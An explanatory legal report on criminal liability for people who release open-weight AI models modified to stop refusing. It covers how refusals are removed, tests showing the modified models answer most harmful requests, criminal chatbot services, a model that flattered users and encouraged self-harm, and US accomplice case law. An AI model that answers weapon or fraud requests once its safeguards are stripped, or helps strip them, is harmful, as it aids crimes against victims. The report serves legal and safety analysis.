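# Personal criminal liability for releasing dangerous modified AI models

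## What a modified model is and what a crime consists of

Some companies that build AI models publish them for anyone to download. Anyone can then alter a copy, for instance so that it stops refusing to help with crimes, and post it online for strangers to use. Criminal law has rules about people who help criminals and people who supply dangerous tools, but legislators wrote nearly all of them before such models existed. Whether those rules cover the person who posts the altered copy, and whether a new law should, depends on a few facts about the technology and some basic ideas of criminal law.

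### Open weights and safeguards

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 117 billion weights, in a file that would fit on a memory stick. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight when anyone can freely download its weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

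Publishing weights has benefits that a court or legislature has to weigh against the risk. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that open weights let people without that money study such models, adapt them to neglected languages or to medical note-taking, and run them without sending private data to anyone.

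Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. Some are filters, separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. When the model runs on a company's servers, the user can only get past the filter by fooling it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filter off (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to decline certain requests. Removing these takes a little work. Refusal training leaves the model's underlying abilities in place, so whoever removes the refusals can use those abilities with almost no further work.

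*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways to delete dangerous knowledge from public models, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. None met all three of its goals, which were to work when a developer applied them after a test had flagged a problem, to survive deliberate retraining, and to spare related useful skills. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues put its resistance to harmful retraining at ten times that of defences added afterwards, with some possible loss of useful ability. Even so, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make it expensive.

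The original developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. When outside testers found that a 2025 update of OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss models, one of which had over three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. OpenAI acknowledged at release that it could neither add protections later nor revoke access. A hosting platform can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere.

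Licences do not restore much control either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the hosting platform Hugging Face and found that licence terms tend to loosen from parent to descendant. A person who downloads a fourth-generation copy may never see the original developer's restrictions.

### What people do to a model, and who they are

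Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the platform's guide for people who post models, sorts derived models by technique: further training, small add-on files, compressed copies, and merges of several models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model in much the same way, as one that inherits another model's weights and then undergoes more training, compression or merging. These labels are of limited use to a prosecutor because liability depends on what the person contributed, and the same label covers further training that might teach a model Icelandic or remove its refusals.

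One contribution a modifier can make is to remove a model's refusals and change nothing else. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's open-weight model before its release. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on a general science test stayed about the same. This kind of modification gives users access to knowledge the model already had.

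Adding knowledge or skill by further training is a different task. Wallace and colleagues also tried to make the model as good as they could at biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they noted that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. An attempt with fewer resources would presumably add less skill. They also pointed out that these skills are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and criminal uses, so a model can pick up dangerous ability as a by-product of ordinary training in science or computer security. This bears on guilt, because the added skill alone proves little about what the trainer wanted.

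A repackager takes someone else's modified model, compresses it to run on an ordinary computer, and posts the result. Compression rounds off the model's weights but leaves it as likely to answer requests as before. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey that counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, found at least 1,055 accounts producing such models and at least 1,011 repackaging them. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged. So the person who removed the safeguards and the person whose file a criminal used will often be strangers.

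Finally, a person can keep the weights on a server and charge customers to send requests. Some sellers do this without modifying a model. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that turned out to resell a closed model whose restrictions the sellers had bypassed with prompts. Those sellers have no modified weights to release, though many of the same offences could apply to them. Other services do run on an altered model. Researchers quoted in The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* found that new versions of a well-known criminal chatbot were adaptations of existing models.

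Five parties are involved. The original developer trains the model and publishes it. The author of a removal tool writes software that lets others remove a model's refusals with little skill. The releaser makes a modified model available to others, whether they removed its refusals, trained it further, repackaged it or sold it. The hosting platform stores and distributes the files. The user asks the model questions and sometimes commits the crime.

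Each of them can try to shift the blame to the next. The creator of one popular removal tool, interviewed for Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, compared AI models to search engines and said criminal use is a consequence of their being tools. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear who should answer for harmful modifications, and Casper and colleagues add that a chain of modifications across several countries makes this harder to determine. The rest of this report focuses on the releaser because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, the releaser is the one who puts a model without its safeguards in many users' hands at once. It discusses the other four only where their position affects the releaser's.

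### The parts of a crime

To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from, divides elements into conduct, the circumstances around it, and its result. When someone releases a modified model, the conduct is usually an upload or a sale. A circumstance might be that the model can give real help with making a weapon, and a result might be a death or stolen money. Many offences require no result. A tool offence, the crime of making, having or supplying a certain kind of tool, is complete even if nobody uses the tool.

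A crime requires an act. Under the Code, a failure to act counts only where the offence itself covers it or another law imposes a duty to act. Suppose a releaser uploads a model in March and learns in June that a gang is using it. Leaving the file online is probably no crime unless a statute requires its removal. Learning of the gang's use in June also doesn't make the March upload a crime, because the mental state has to accompany the act. A seller who learns the same thing and then renews the gang's subscription is in a worse position, because the renewal is a new act done with that knowledge.

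The mental state is what the accused intended, knew or consciously risked. The Code has four levels, and a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. The examples below apply each level to a person who releases a model that a stranger later uses for fraud.

| Mental state | Test in the Code, in short | The releaser and the later fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | Posts the model so that people can commit fraud with it |
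| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Has no wish for fraud, but is practically certain that the release will lead to it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a serious risk of fraud, has no adequate reason to run it, and posts anyway |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Never thinks about fraud, where any reasonable person would have |

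Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, given the purpose of the conduct. The benefits of open models are therefore relevant at a criminal trial, since a risk that is unjustifiable for a prank may be justifiable for medical research.

Knowledge is more complicated than the table suggests. A releaser whose model has been downloaded fifty thousand times might be practically certain that somebody will use it to commit fraud, yet not know of any particular fraud. Whether that general knowledge is enough depends on the offence, and this is one of the main difficulties in treating a releaser as an accomplice. Deliberate ignorance gives little protection. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe otherwise. A releaser who strongly suspects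 that a model gives working weapons advice, and avoids testing it for that reason, therefore counts as knowing that it does.

Each element of a crime can require a different mental state. A statute might require knowledge for uploading the file but only recklessness about what it could do. If a statute does not mention mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default, though it allows offences with no mental state requirement for minor violations and where the legislature has plainly chosen that. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* enacts the same four levels, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Federal statutes use their own wording, and other countries divide mental states differently. German law, for example, mostly uses intent and negligence, and treats a result as intentional if the person foresaw it as possible and accepted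 it.

Ignorance of the law is generally no defence. But some federal offences, including export-control crimes, require wilfulness, which for those offences means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The Code treats "wilfully" as little more than "knowingly", so the word's meaning has to be checked in each statute.

### Criminal and civil, person and company

Criminal liability means the state prosecutes and a court can impose prison, a fine and a criminal record. Civil liability means an injured person, or sometimes a regulator, sues for money or an order to stop, and usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The same upload could lead to both.

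Much of the current legislative effort in the United States concerns companies' civil or regulatory duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms and give the government power to block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House draft that would make it easier for people to sue AI developers for damages. Neither is aimed at a private individual with an anonymous account and no assets worth suing for. That gap is a large part of the case for considering criminal law.

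A company can commit crimes too, and the Code's definition of "person" includes a corporation where relevant. A court can fine a company but cannot imprison it. An employee who personally commits an offence is guilty of it, even if they committed it while working for a company.

Some companies offer modified models openly. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto start-up that offers a modified Chinese open-weight model for offensive security work but still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Wright found no federal policy that required developers to build in particular safeguards. Commercial and hobbyist work can also overlap. 10a Labs traced one commercial service that had commissioned its model from a well-known individual producer, and volunteers then repackaged that model 73 times.

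### Three releases

Three invented releases, each close to things that people have really done, serve as test cases for every rule that follows.

In the hobbyist release, a programmer takes a popular general-purpose open-weight model, removes its refusals without adding new capabilities, and posts the weights for free under a long-standing username. The description says the model is for research and fiction and asks users to obey the law. The hobbyist assumes a few strangers will misuse it but knows of no one in particular. Some months later, a fraudster the hobbyist has never met writes scam messages with a copy that a third person repackaged. Hobbyists like this are probably the most common releasers, since 61% of the producers 10a Labs identified had published a single model.

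In the paid service case, someone runs a modified open-weight model on rented servers and charges a monthly fee. Customers never receive the weights. The seller advertises on a criminal forum, promises help with fraud and malware, and answers customers' questions, some of which make their plans obvious. Several customers later steal money. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a real service much like this one, which the security company Sophos found in August 2026. Its tiers ranged from $35 to $75 a month. When Sophos asked for simple malware, the service supplied source code, which the researchers did not run. They suspected, with low confidence, that the service was built on an open-weight model from Alibaba.

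A person with some scientific training makes the specialised model by collecting specialist material and training an open-weight model until it gives better help with making a biological weapon. The person then posts the weights anonymously with a note that states the purpose. Nobody knows who has downloaded the model, and no attack has followed. OpenAI built roughly similar models for the tests that Wallace and colleagues describe, but did not release the weights. Publicly available modified models are already used for a different grave crime. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

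A prosecutor must first establish what the person released and how dangerous it is. The prosecutor then considers the general offences, asking whether the releaser is an accomplice to a later crime and, if no later crime can be proved, whether making or supplying the model is itself an offence. Both answers may depend on whether the person published a file or ran a service. The prosecutor then considers export controls, the few laws that already mention AI models, and the limits that free-speech law sets on all of these. A legislator must also ask whether prosecution would deter releases and how to word an offence that covers specialised models without also covering hobbyists.

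## Establishing what was released and how dangerous it is

Most of the offences a prosecutor might charge depend on what the modified model can do, or on what the releaser knew it could do. The prosecutor therefore has to establish how the model differs from the original, which requests it now answers that the original refused, and whether its answers would help anybody commit a crime. The last of these is the hardest to prove, and most published tests don't measure it.

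### What the releaser changed

The page where a model is posted is a good place to start. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 candidate models from Hugging Face for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use uncensored models. Descriptions there are often incomplete, but two reviewers could still work out how 98% of the 11,598 models classed as uncensored had been made. Sometimes the clue was indirect, as when one description did not mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content.

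An expert witness can download the modified model and its parent and ask both the same questions. Since both files are public, the defence can repeat the test, which it usually could not do with a company's private system.

A drop in refusals does not prove that the releaser wanted it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a well-meaning developer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals by training it further on harmless data, then publishes the result. The word "uncensored" in the model's name would be far better evidence against that explanation than a test score. The original model may also have had no safeguards to remove. WormGPT, the criminal chatbot whose newer versions adapt other models, reportedly ran at first on GPT-J-6B, an old open model that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored in its original form.

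The expert also cannot assume that removing a model's refusals left everything else the same. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave a betting task to original models and to versions modified by abliteration, hobbyist slang for a way of removing refusals. The modified versions of Google's Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals, and those of Alibaba's Qwen 7.4 points more often. One family became less confident and the other more confident. These side effects are small, but they are a reason to test the actual file instead of relying on the original developer's published results.

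### Willingness and ability

Willingness here means the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and ability means whether the answers are good enough to use. A small model that does not refuse requests may answer a question about nerve agents confidently but incorrectly. It would then score high on willingness and close to zero on ability.

Removing a model's refusals mostly changes which requests it answers and has little effect on its ability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) tested three versions of a Meta model on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The original scored 0.87, the version without refusals 0.81, and a version with further training 1.41. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covers more models, including recent ones, and has a similar result. Across 42 models without refusals, the change in measured capability ranged from a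 loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. So when a releaser has only removed refusals, the original model's performance is usually the best evidence of the released model's ability. When a releaser has trained the model further, someone has to measure the new ability directly.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to combine a model's compliance and knowledge into one score. They measured how often a model answered 1,111 dangerous requests about biological, chemical and computer attacks, and multiplied that rate by its accuracy on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. A model that gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and answers 5% of the dangerous requests scores 0.035. If someone removes its refusals and it answers 95%, the score rises to 0.665, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

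The difference between those scores is called the safety gap. It widened with model size in the two families tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. A prosecutor therefore can't use results from the largest model in a family to show that a small one is dangerous.

A defence lawyer would quickly notice that a model can outscore a more knowledgeable one on this measure by guessing. With four options per question, a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If it also never refuses, it scores 0.25, seven times the score of the knowledgeable model that still refuses. Dombrowski and colleagues present the measure as a limited estimate. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such set and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk.

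### What tests of willingness leave out

The best-known figures about modified models all measure willingness to comply with unsafe requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) compared 20 modified models with 5 originals and found that the modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for the originals. Another AI model scored the responses, with some manual checks, and vague answers that offered no real guidance counted as compliance.

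The choice of questions matters even more for a criminal court. Of Sokhansanj's 49 requests, 23 concern Chinese rules, including one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence. Answering others, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, would help with a crime almost anywhere. An American jury would learn very little from an average over both kinds, so the prosecution would need separate results for requests that match the charge.

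Lin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 84 uncensored and 22 ordinary models, using 55 requests drawn from 11 kinds of harm. The uncensored models answered 69.29% of the requests and the ordinary models 23.12%. Two AI models also rated how harmful each response was from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged above 4. These ratings come a little closer to measuring what a model can do, but they do not establish that the malware ran or that the recipe worked.

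The highest rates come from the security company Alice. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that Alice removed the refusals from six models and gave each one 110 requests on subjects from biological weapons to phishing. The modified models answered 96 to 100% of them. Alice sells AI safety services, and it scored only whether the models answered. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes tests the Financial Times ran with Alice. The reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware. The modified model then answered several questions, including one about the lethal dose of a well-known poison. Toxicology references print that figure, so the test shows that the model no longer refused, but not that its answer would help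 a poisoner.

Even the count of refusals depends on the method. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* scored about 72,000 responses twice, once by searching for typical refusal phrases and once with a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise refusals. The phrase search found refusals in 43.3% of responses and the classifier in 35.0%, and the two methods disagreed on a quarter of the responses. Of the modified models' answers that were not refusals, 65.8% were cut off at the length limit, so nobody knows whether the complete answers would have been useful. An expert who reports a single compliance rate in court should expect questions about both the scoring method and the cut-off answers.

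### How many there are

Published counts of modified models differ by a factor of three, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Count | What the count includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original models without safeguards, leaving out repackaged copies |
| Michigan Public | Over 6,000 in May 2026, about 600 in 2024 | Models on Hugging Face whose refusals someone removed with one common technique |
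| Sokhansanj | 8,608 in September 2025 | Models that match keywords such as "uncensored", but also "roleplay" |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 in July 2025 | 8,647 compressed copies, and some original models that never had safeguards |

The tenfold rise that Michigan Public reports is the most useful figure because it compares the same kind of thing. None of the four figures is a count of dangerous models. For example, Lin and colleagues' most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral.

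Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 models, but Hugging Face does not publish how many people were behind them, and someone who runs a model on a fresh machine may download it again. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads. The figures for a releaser's own model are much more relevant to what the releaser knew than the total is.

### Added risk

Even if the prosecutor shows that a model answers dangerous requests well, the defence can argue that the release made no difference. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. To assess the marginal risk of a modified model, a court would need to compare the model with at least three things a criminal could have used instead.

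One baseline is the original model, which rarely refuses every request. One of the five unmodified models Sokhansanj tested complied with 41% of the requests. The increase in compliance is the modified model's compliance rate minus the original's.

The modified versions already online are another point of comparison. The creator of a popular tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Someone who posts a similar version a month later adds very little danger, unless theirs is noticeably better or easier to run.

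The third comparison, with web search, is the hardest to make because it requires human participants. A proper test would give one group the model and another only a search engine, set both a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and compare how far each group got. None of the compliance studies described above did this.

Companies can partly compare a modified model with existing tools. Wallace and colleagues deliberately made a version of OpenAI's open model more dangerous and found that it did less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level for biology and hacking. It might have added slightly to the biological capability already available from open models. These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the open model. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison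 with existing tools. A prosecutor's expert will also have far less money than OpenAI.

Test results also go out of date. Sokhansanj, the Financial Times, and Dombrowski and colleagues all worked with models that today's open models have surpassed. Their findings on whether models will answer dangerous requests probably still apply, since University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers got past the safeguards of all 21 leading open models they tried. Their findings on how capable the models are do not carry over, so a 2025 result that an uncensored model gave poor advice on a weapon is no evidence about a model from late 2026. A trial should compare the released model with those available on the date of the upload, because guilt depends on the risk the releaser took then, and better models published afterwards would make almost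 any old release look harmless.

A good objection to relying on added risk at all is that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If every releaser can point to the previous one, nobody is responsible for the total. Criminal law does not usually accept this excuse elsewhere. For example, a drug dealer cannot escape liability by proving that another dealer was on the same corner. Added risk seems most relevant where an offence requires recklessness, since the jury then has to decide whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. It matters less for an offence that covers any model with a certain ability, although it might still affect the sentence.

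### Evidence of real misuse

The strongest evidence concerns images. Modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, as noted in the previous section. With these models, there is almost no difference between complying with a harmful request and being able to fulfil it, because the image is itself the illegal product and investigators can see that the model worked.

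The evidence is thinner for text models. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web services to named uncensored models by looking at settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Of these services, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had renamed two public models, apparently to hide their origin. However, only 32 of the 16,106 listings the researchers collected from three criminal forums concerned uncensored models. In mid-2025, criminals either had little interest in these models or were not discussing them on those forums.

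Evidence of how people use such models is anecdotal, according to Michigan Public. In one example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a named building. The report does not identify the model or indicate that an attack took place.

The evidence on computer attacks is mostly about AI tools in general. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-linked groups use AI to assist their operations, and warn that open weights can let more such actors work without oversight. Neither point is strong evidence against a particular releaser, because an attacker may be using a closed model, or an open one exactly as its developer published it.

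Public reports very rarely connect a particular crime to one named modified model. The models run on the user's own computer, offline if the user likes, so no company logs the requests. The best chance of making the connection is probably a seized computer that holds both the model file and saved conversations with the model. If the file is identical to the one the releaser uploaded, the match is easy to prove. But if a repackager compressed it first, the raw files will not match, and the prosecutor must rely on the repackager's description of where it came from. Developers are experimenting with hidden marks in a model's weights that would identify its descendants, but these are hard to preserve once other people can alter the model.

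### The three releases

For the hobbyist release, the technical facts are easy to establish but do not help the prosecution much. Testing the modified model against the original would show that the refusals are gone and the abilities are about the same. Writing a plausible scam message takes little ability, so the model could certainly have done it, but so could hundreds of others that were already online. The fraudster also used a repackaged copy, which makes the link to the hobbyist's upload harder to prove. The hobbyist can also point to lawful uses, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks that Michigan Public mentions.

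Investigators have no file to download from the paid service, and until they seize the server they can only test the model as customers. The seller's advertisements promise help with fraud and malware, which is strong evidence of the model's willingness. To establish its ability, someone has to run the code it writes in a safe environment and see what that code does. Sophos did not do this with the real service it investigated. If the server holds customers' conversations, they could show which answers a thief received and used, which is better evidence than any benchmark.

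The case about the specialised model depends almost entirely on whether the extra training made it more capable. The note released with the weights already states the purpose, and a high compliance rate would add nothing to that evidence. One person with far fewer resources than the adversary Wallace and colleagues assumed may have produced a model that is no better than the original, or worse. Testing this would require biologists with the right clearance, harmless stand-in tasks, and comparisons with the original model and with ordinary search. The court might have to hear some of the results in private, since a detailed account of what the model gets right would be useful to someone trying to build the weapon.

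## Is the releaser an accomplice to a later crime?

Suppose the fraudster in the hobbyist release steals someone's savings with messages the modified model wrote. The hobbyist has not defrauded anyone, so a prosecutor who wants to charge the hobbyist with the fraud needs accomplice liability, which makes a person guilty of a crime someone else commits. Under the federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2, anyone who aids or abets a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it (the principal). For wire fraud, that is usually up to twenty years in prison.

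The prosecutor has to prove that somebody committed a crime, that the releaser did something to help, and that the releaser intended the crime to succeed. Most cases against releasers would fail because the prosecutor could not prove intent.

### The crime and the help

The releaser can be an accomplice only if someone else committed the crime, or at least attempted it. The prosecutor doesn't have to convict that person first. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an accomplice's conviction even though a jury had acquitted the principal of the same offences. But the prosecutor must show that the crime happened and that the criminal used the releaser's model, which is difficult when the model runs offline on the criminal's own computer.

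Very little help is enough, and it can relate to only one part of the crime. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *To aid and abet violation of 18 USC § 924c* (2014), a person who helps with a drug deal can be an accomplice to using a gun during the deal, even if they do nothing to advance the use of the gun. The help also doesn't have to be necessary, so the hobbyist can't avoid liability at this stage by showing that the fraudster could have downloaded hundreds of similar models.

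The help does have to be an act. Uploading a file is one, but here too, leaving it online rarely counts.

### Counterfeit money, sugar and morphine

Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York gave the standard definition of the required intent in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Peoni knew that the notes were fake and that somebody would eventually try to spend them, but Hand overturned the conviction. An accomplice must participate in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and Peoni had no interest in what Regno did with the notes after paying for them. NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, wrote in a 2013 brief that every federal court of appeals had adopted Hand's test.

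Peoni's position was worse than the hobbyist's in one respect, because counterfeit notes have no lawful use. Otherwise their positions are quite similar, since in both cases a stranger stands between the supplier and the criminal, and the supplier has no stake in the crime.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had supplied sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The charge was conspiracy, but Hand applied the same idea, that a seller who knows about the buyer's crime becomes a party to it only by doing something to promote it. The Supreme Court also ruled for the suppliers, but on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show they knew of the conspiracy.

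The supplier lost in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

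The Supreme Court also relied on the difference between morphine and sugar. Sugar is an ordinary product, and a large order for it has many innocent explanations. The law restricted morphine because of its potential for harm, so a seller who filled enormous orders for it had much stronger reason to know what the buyer was doing. A general-purpose model without refusals seems closer to sugar, and a model trained for one kind of weapon closer to morphine. The comparison is imperfect because the law required order forms and registration for morphine, which sellers could use to identify suspicious sales, and no similar system exists for model weights.

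These cases left open whether a seller who knows exactly what a buyer plans, and doesn't care, is an accomplice. Kagan (2014), in *Rosemond v. United States*, came close to answering that question. The case arose from a marijuana sale that ended in gunfire. The Court held that a person who actively takes part in such a crime, knowing in advance that a partner will carry a gun, has the intent needed for the gun offence. It makes no difference, Kagan wrote, whether he takes part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". But a footnote set aside people who help a crime only incidentally, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the gun. SCOTUSblog observed that the footnote left it unclear whether an accomplice must intend the crime or only know about it. A releaser who posts a file and never meets its users is much more like the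 shop owner than like Rosemond.

There is a reasonable case for making knowledge of the criminal's purpose enough for accomplice liability. Judge John Parker argued in *Backun v. United States* (1940) that guilt should depend on helping the criminal, and that a seller who has learned the buyer's unlawful purpose may not ignore it. The opposing argument is that shopkeepers would then have to investigate their customers or refuse to serve anyone they suspected. The American Law Institute considered a Model Penal Code rule covering knowing and substantial help, but rejected it in favour of requiring purpose. For open-weight models, the practical worry is that almost every publisher of a capable model, including the original developer, knows in a general way that somebody will misuse it.

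### Products that anyone can use

The Supreme Court has recently decided three cases about companies that knew some of their customers were breaking the law, and the companies won all three.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS terrorist attack sued social media companies whose platforms the group had used to recruit and raise money. The companies knew about this and did not remove enough of the accounts. The Supreme Court found that they had treated ISIS like any of their billion other users and had not encouraged it, and ordered the suit dismissed.

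The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is the most useful of the three for a prosecutor. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, arguing that they were accomplices to illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. The justices had little doubt that such sales take place and that the manufacturers know it, but they ruled unanimously for the manufacturers because Mexico had not identified any transaction that a particular manufacturer helped with. A defendant can be an accomplice to a whole category of crime, but only if the help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The manufacturers sold to independent distributors on the same terms whether or not the dealers further down the chain obeyed the law.

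Mexico also pointed out that the manufacturers made military-style rifles and pistols with names like "El Jefe", which cartel members liked. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that many law-abiding people buy these guns too. It also gave little weight to the complaint that the manufacturers could have made serial numbers harder to remove, since federal law did not require that.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Over about two years, Cox received 163,148 infringement notices but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court reversed the finding of liability, holding that knowing customers will infringe is not enough. A provider is liable only if it induced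 the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought this rule too narrow. Under the common law of aiding and abetting, she wrote, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be an accomplice even without wanting the shooting. Cox was not liable under this theory either, because each notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it.

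All three were civil cases, and they carry over to criminal trials to different degrees. *Smith & Wesson* carries over almost completely because the Court applied § 2 itself. A statute shields gun manufacturers from most lawsuits, so Mexico could sue only by alleging a crime. *Taamneh* interpreted a civil anti-terrorism statute but relied heavily on criminal cases, including Hand's test. *Cox* is a copyright decision and does not bind a court in a fraud trial, although defence lawyers will cite it and its idea of a tailored service is useful.

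A prosecutor also has a much heavier burden than Mexico, which lost before trial, when it only had to allege a plausible case. But a prosecutor can get a warrant for the releaser's messages, and Mexico had nothing comparable when it drafted its complaint.

### Backpage and FedEx

Two federal prosecutions suggest what those messages would need to contain. *Artificial Guilt*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on generative AI and criminal liability, compares the two cases at length.

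A federal indictment in 2018 charged seven people involved in Backpage, a classified advertising website, with facilitating prostitution and other offences. The main charge was under the Travel Act, which has an intent requirement similar to that for accomplices. Staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on wording that would pass the site's own checks. The company capped the number of reports it sent to the national centre for missing children, and sought the business left when its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty and testified. In 2023 a jury convicted two other executives of Travel Act offences and money laundering, and the co-founder Michael Lacey of a single money-laundering count.

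FedEx faced drug charges in 2014 for delivering pills for illegal online pharmacies. The indictment alleged that drug regulators and Congress had warned the company repeatedly, and that it kept delivering even after some pharmacy owners were arrested. Its competitor UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial before a judge who had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent. He asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with the company regularly and never told it to stop. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explaining why. The judge never ruled, so the case set no precedent, but it indicates how hard it is to prove intent against a supplier who treats everyone alike.

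Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. FedEx carried parcels for illegal pharmacies as it did for everyone else, whereas Backpage's advice on rewording an advertisement helped only people selling something illegal. For a releaser, the equivalent of Backpage's advice would be showing a customer how to phrase a request for malware, or doing extra training because a known fraudster asked for it. Prosecutors have won convictions against developers of hacking tools on similar evidence of dealings with their customers. The Justice Department said in August 2025 that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

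### Is removing a safeguard proof of intent?

A prosecutor might argue that the modification itself makes a releaser's intent obvious, since a person who removes a model's refusals must want it to answer harmful requests. Just Security lists "intentionally configuring models to bypass safety filters" among the conduct that prosecutors and courts will look for. The argument also avoids the companies' best point in the civil cases, that they had only failed to prevent something, because the releaser removed a working safeguard. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court counted even a failure to develop filters as some evidence of intent to encourage piracy, alongside the company's advertising, but said that such a failure would not be enough alone.

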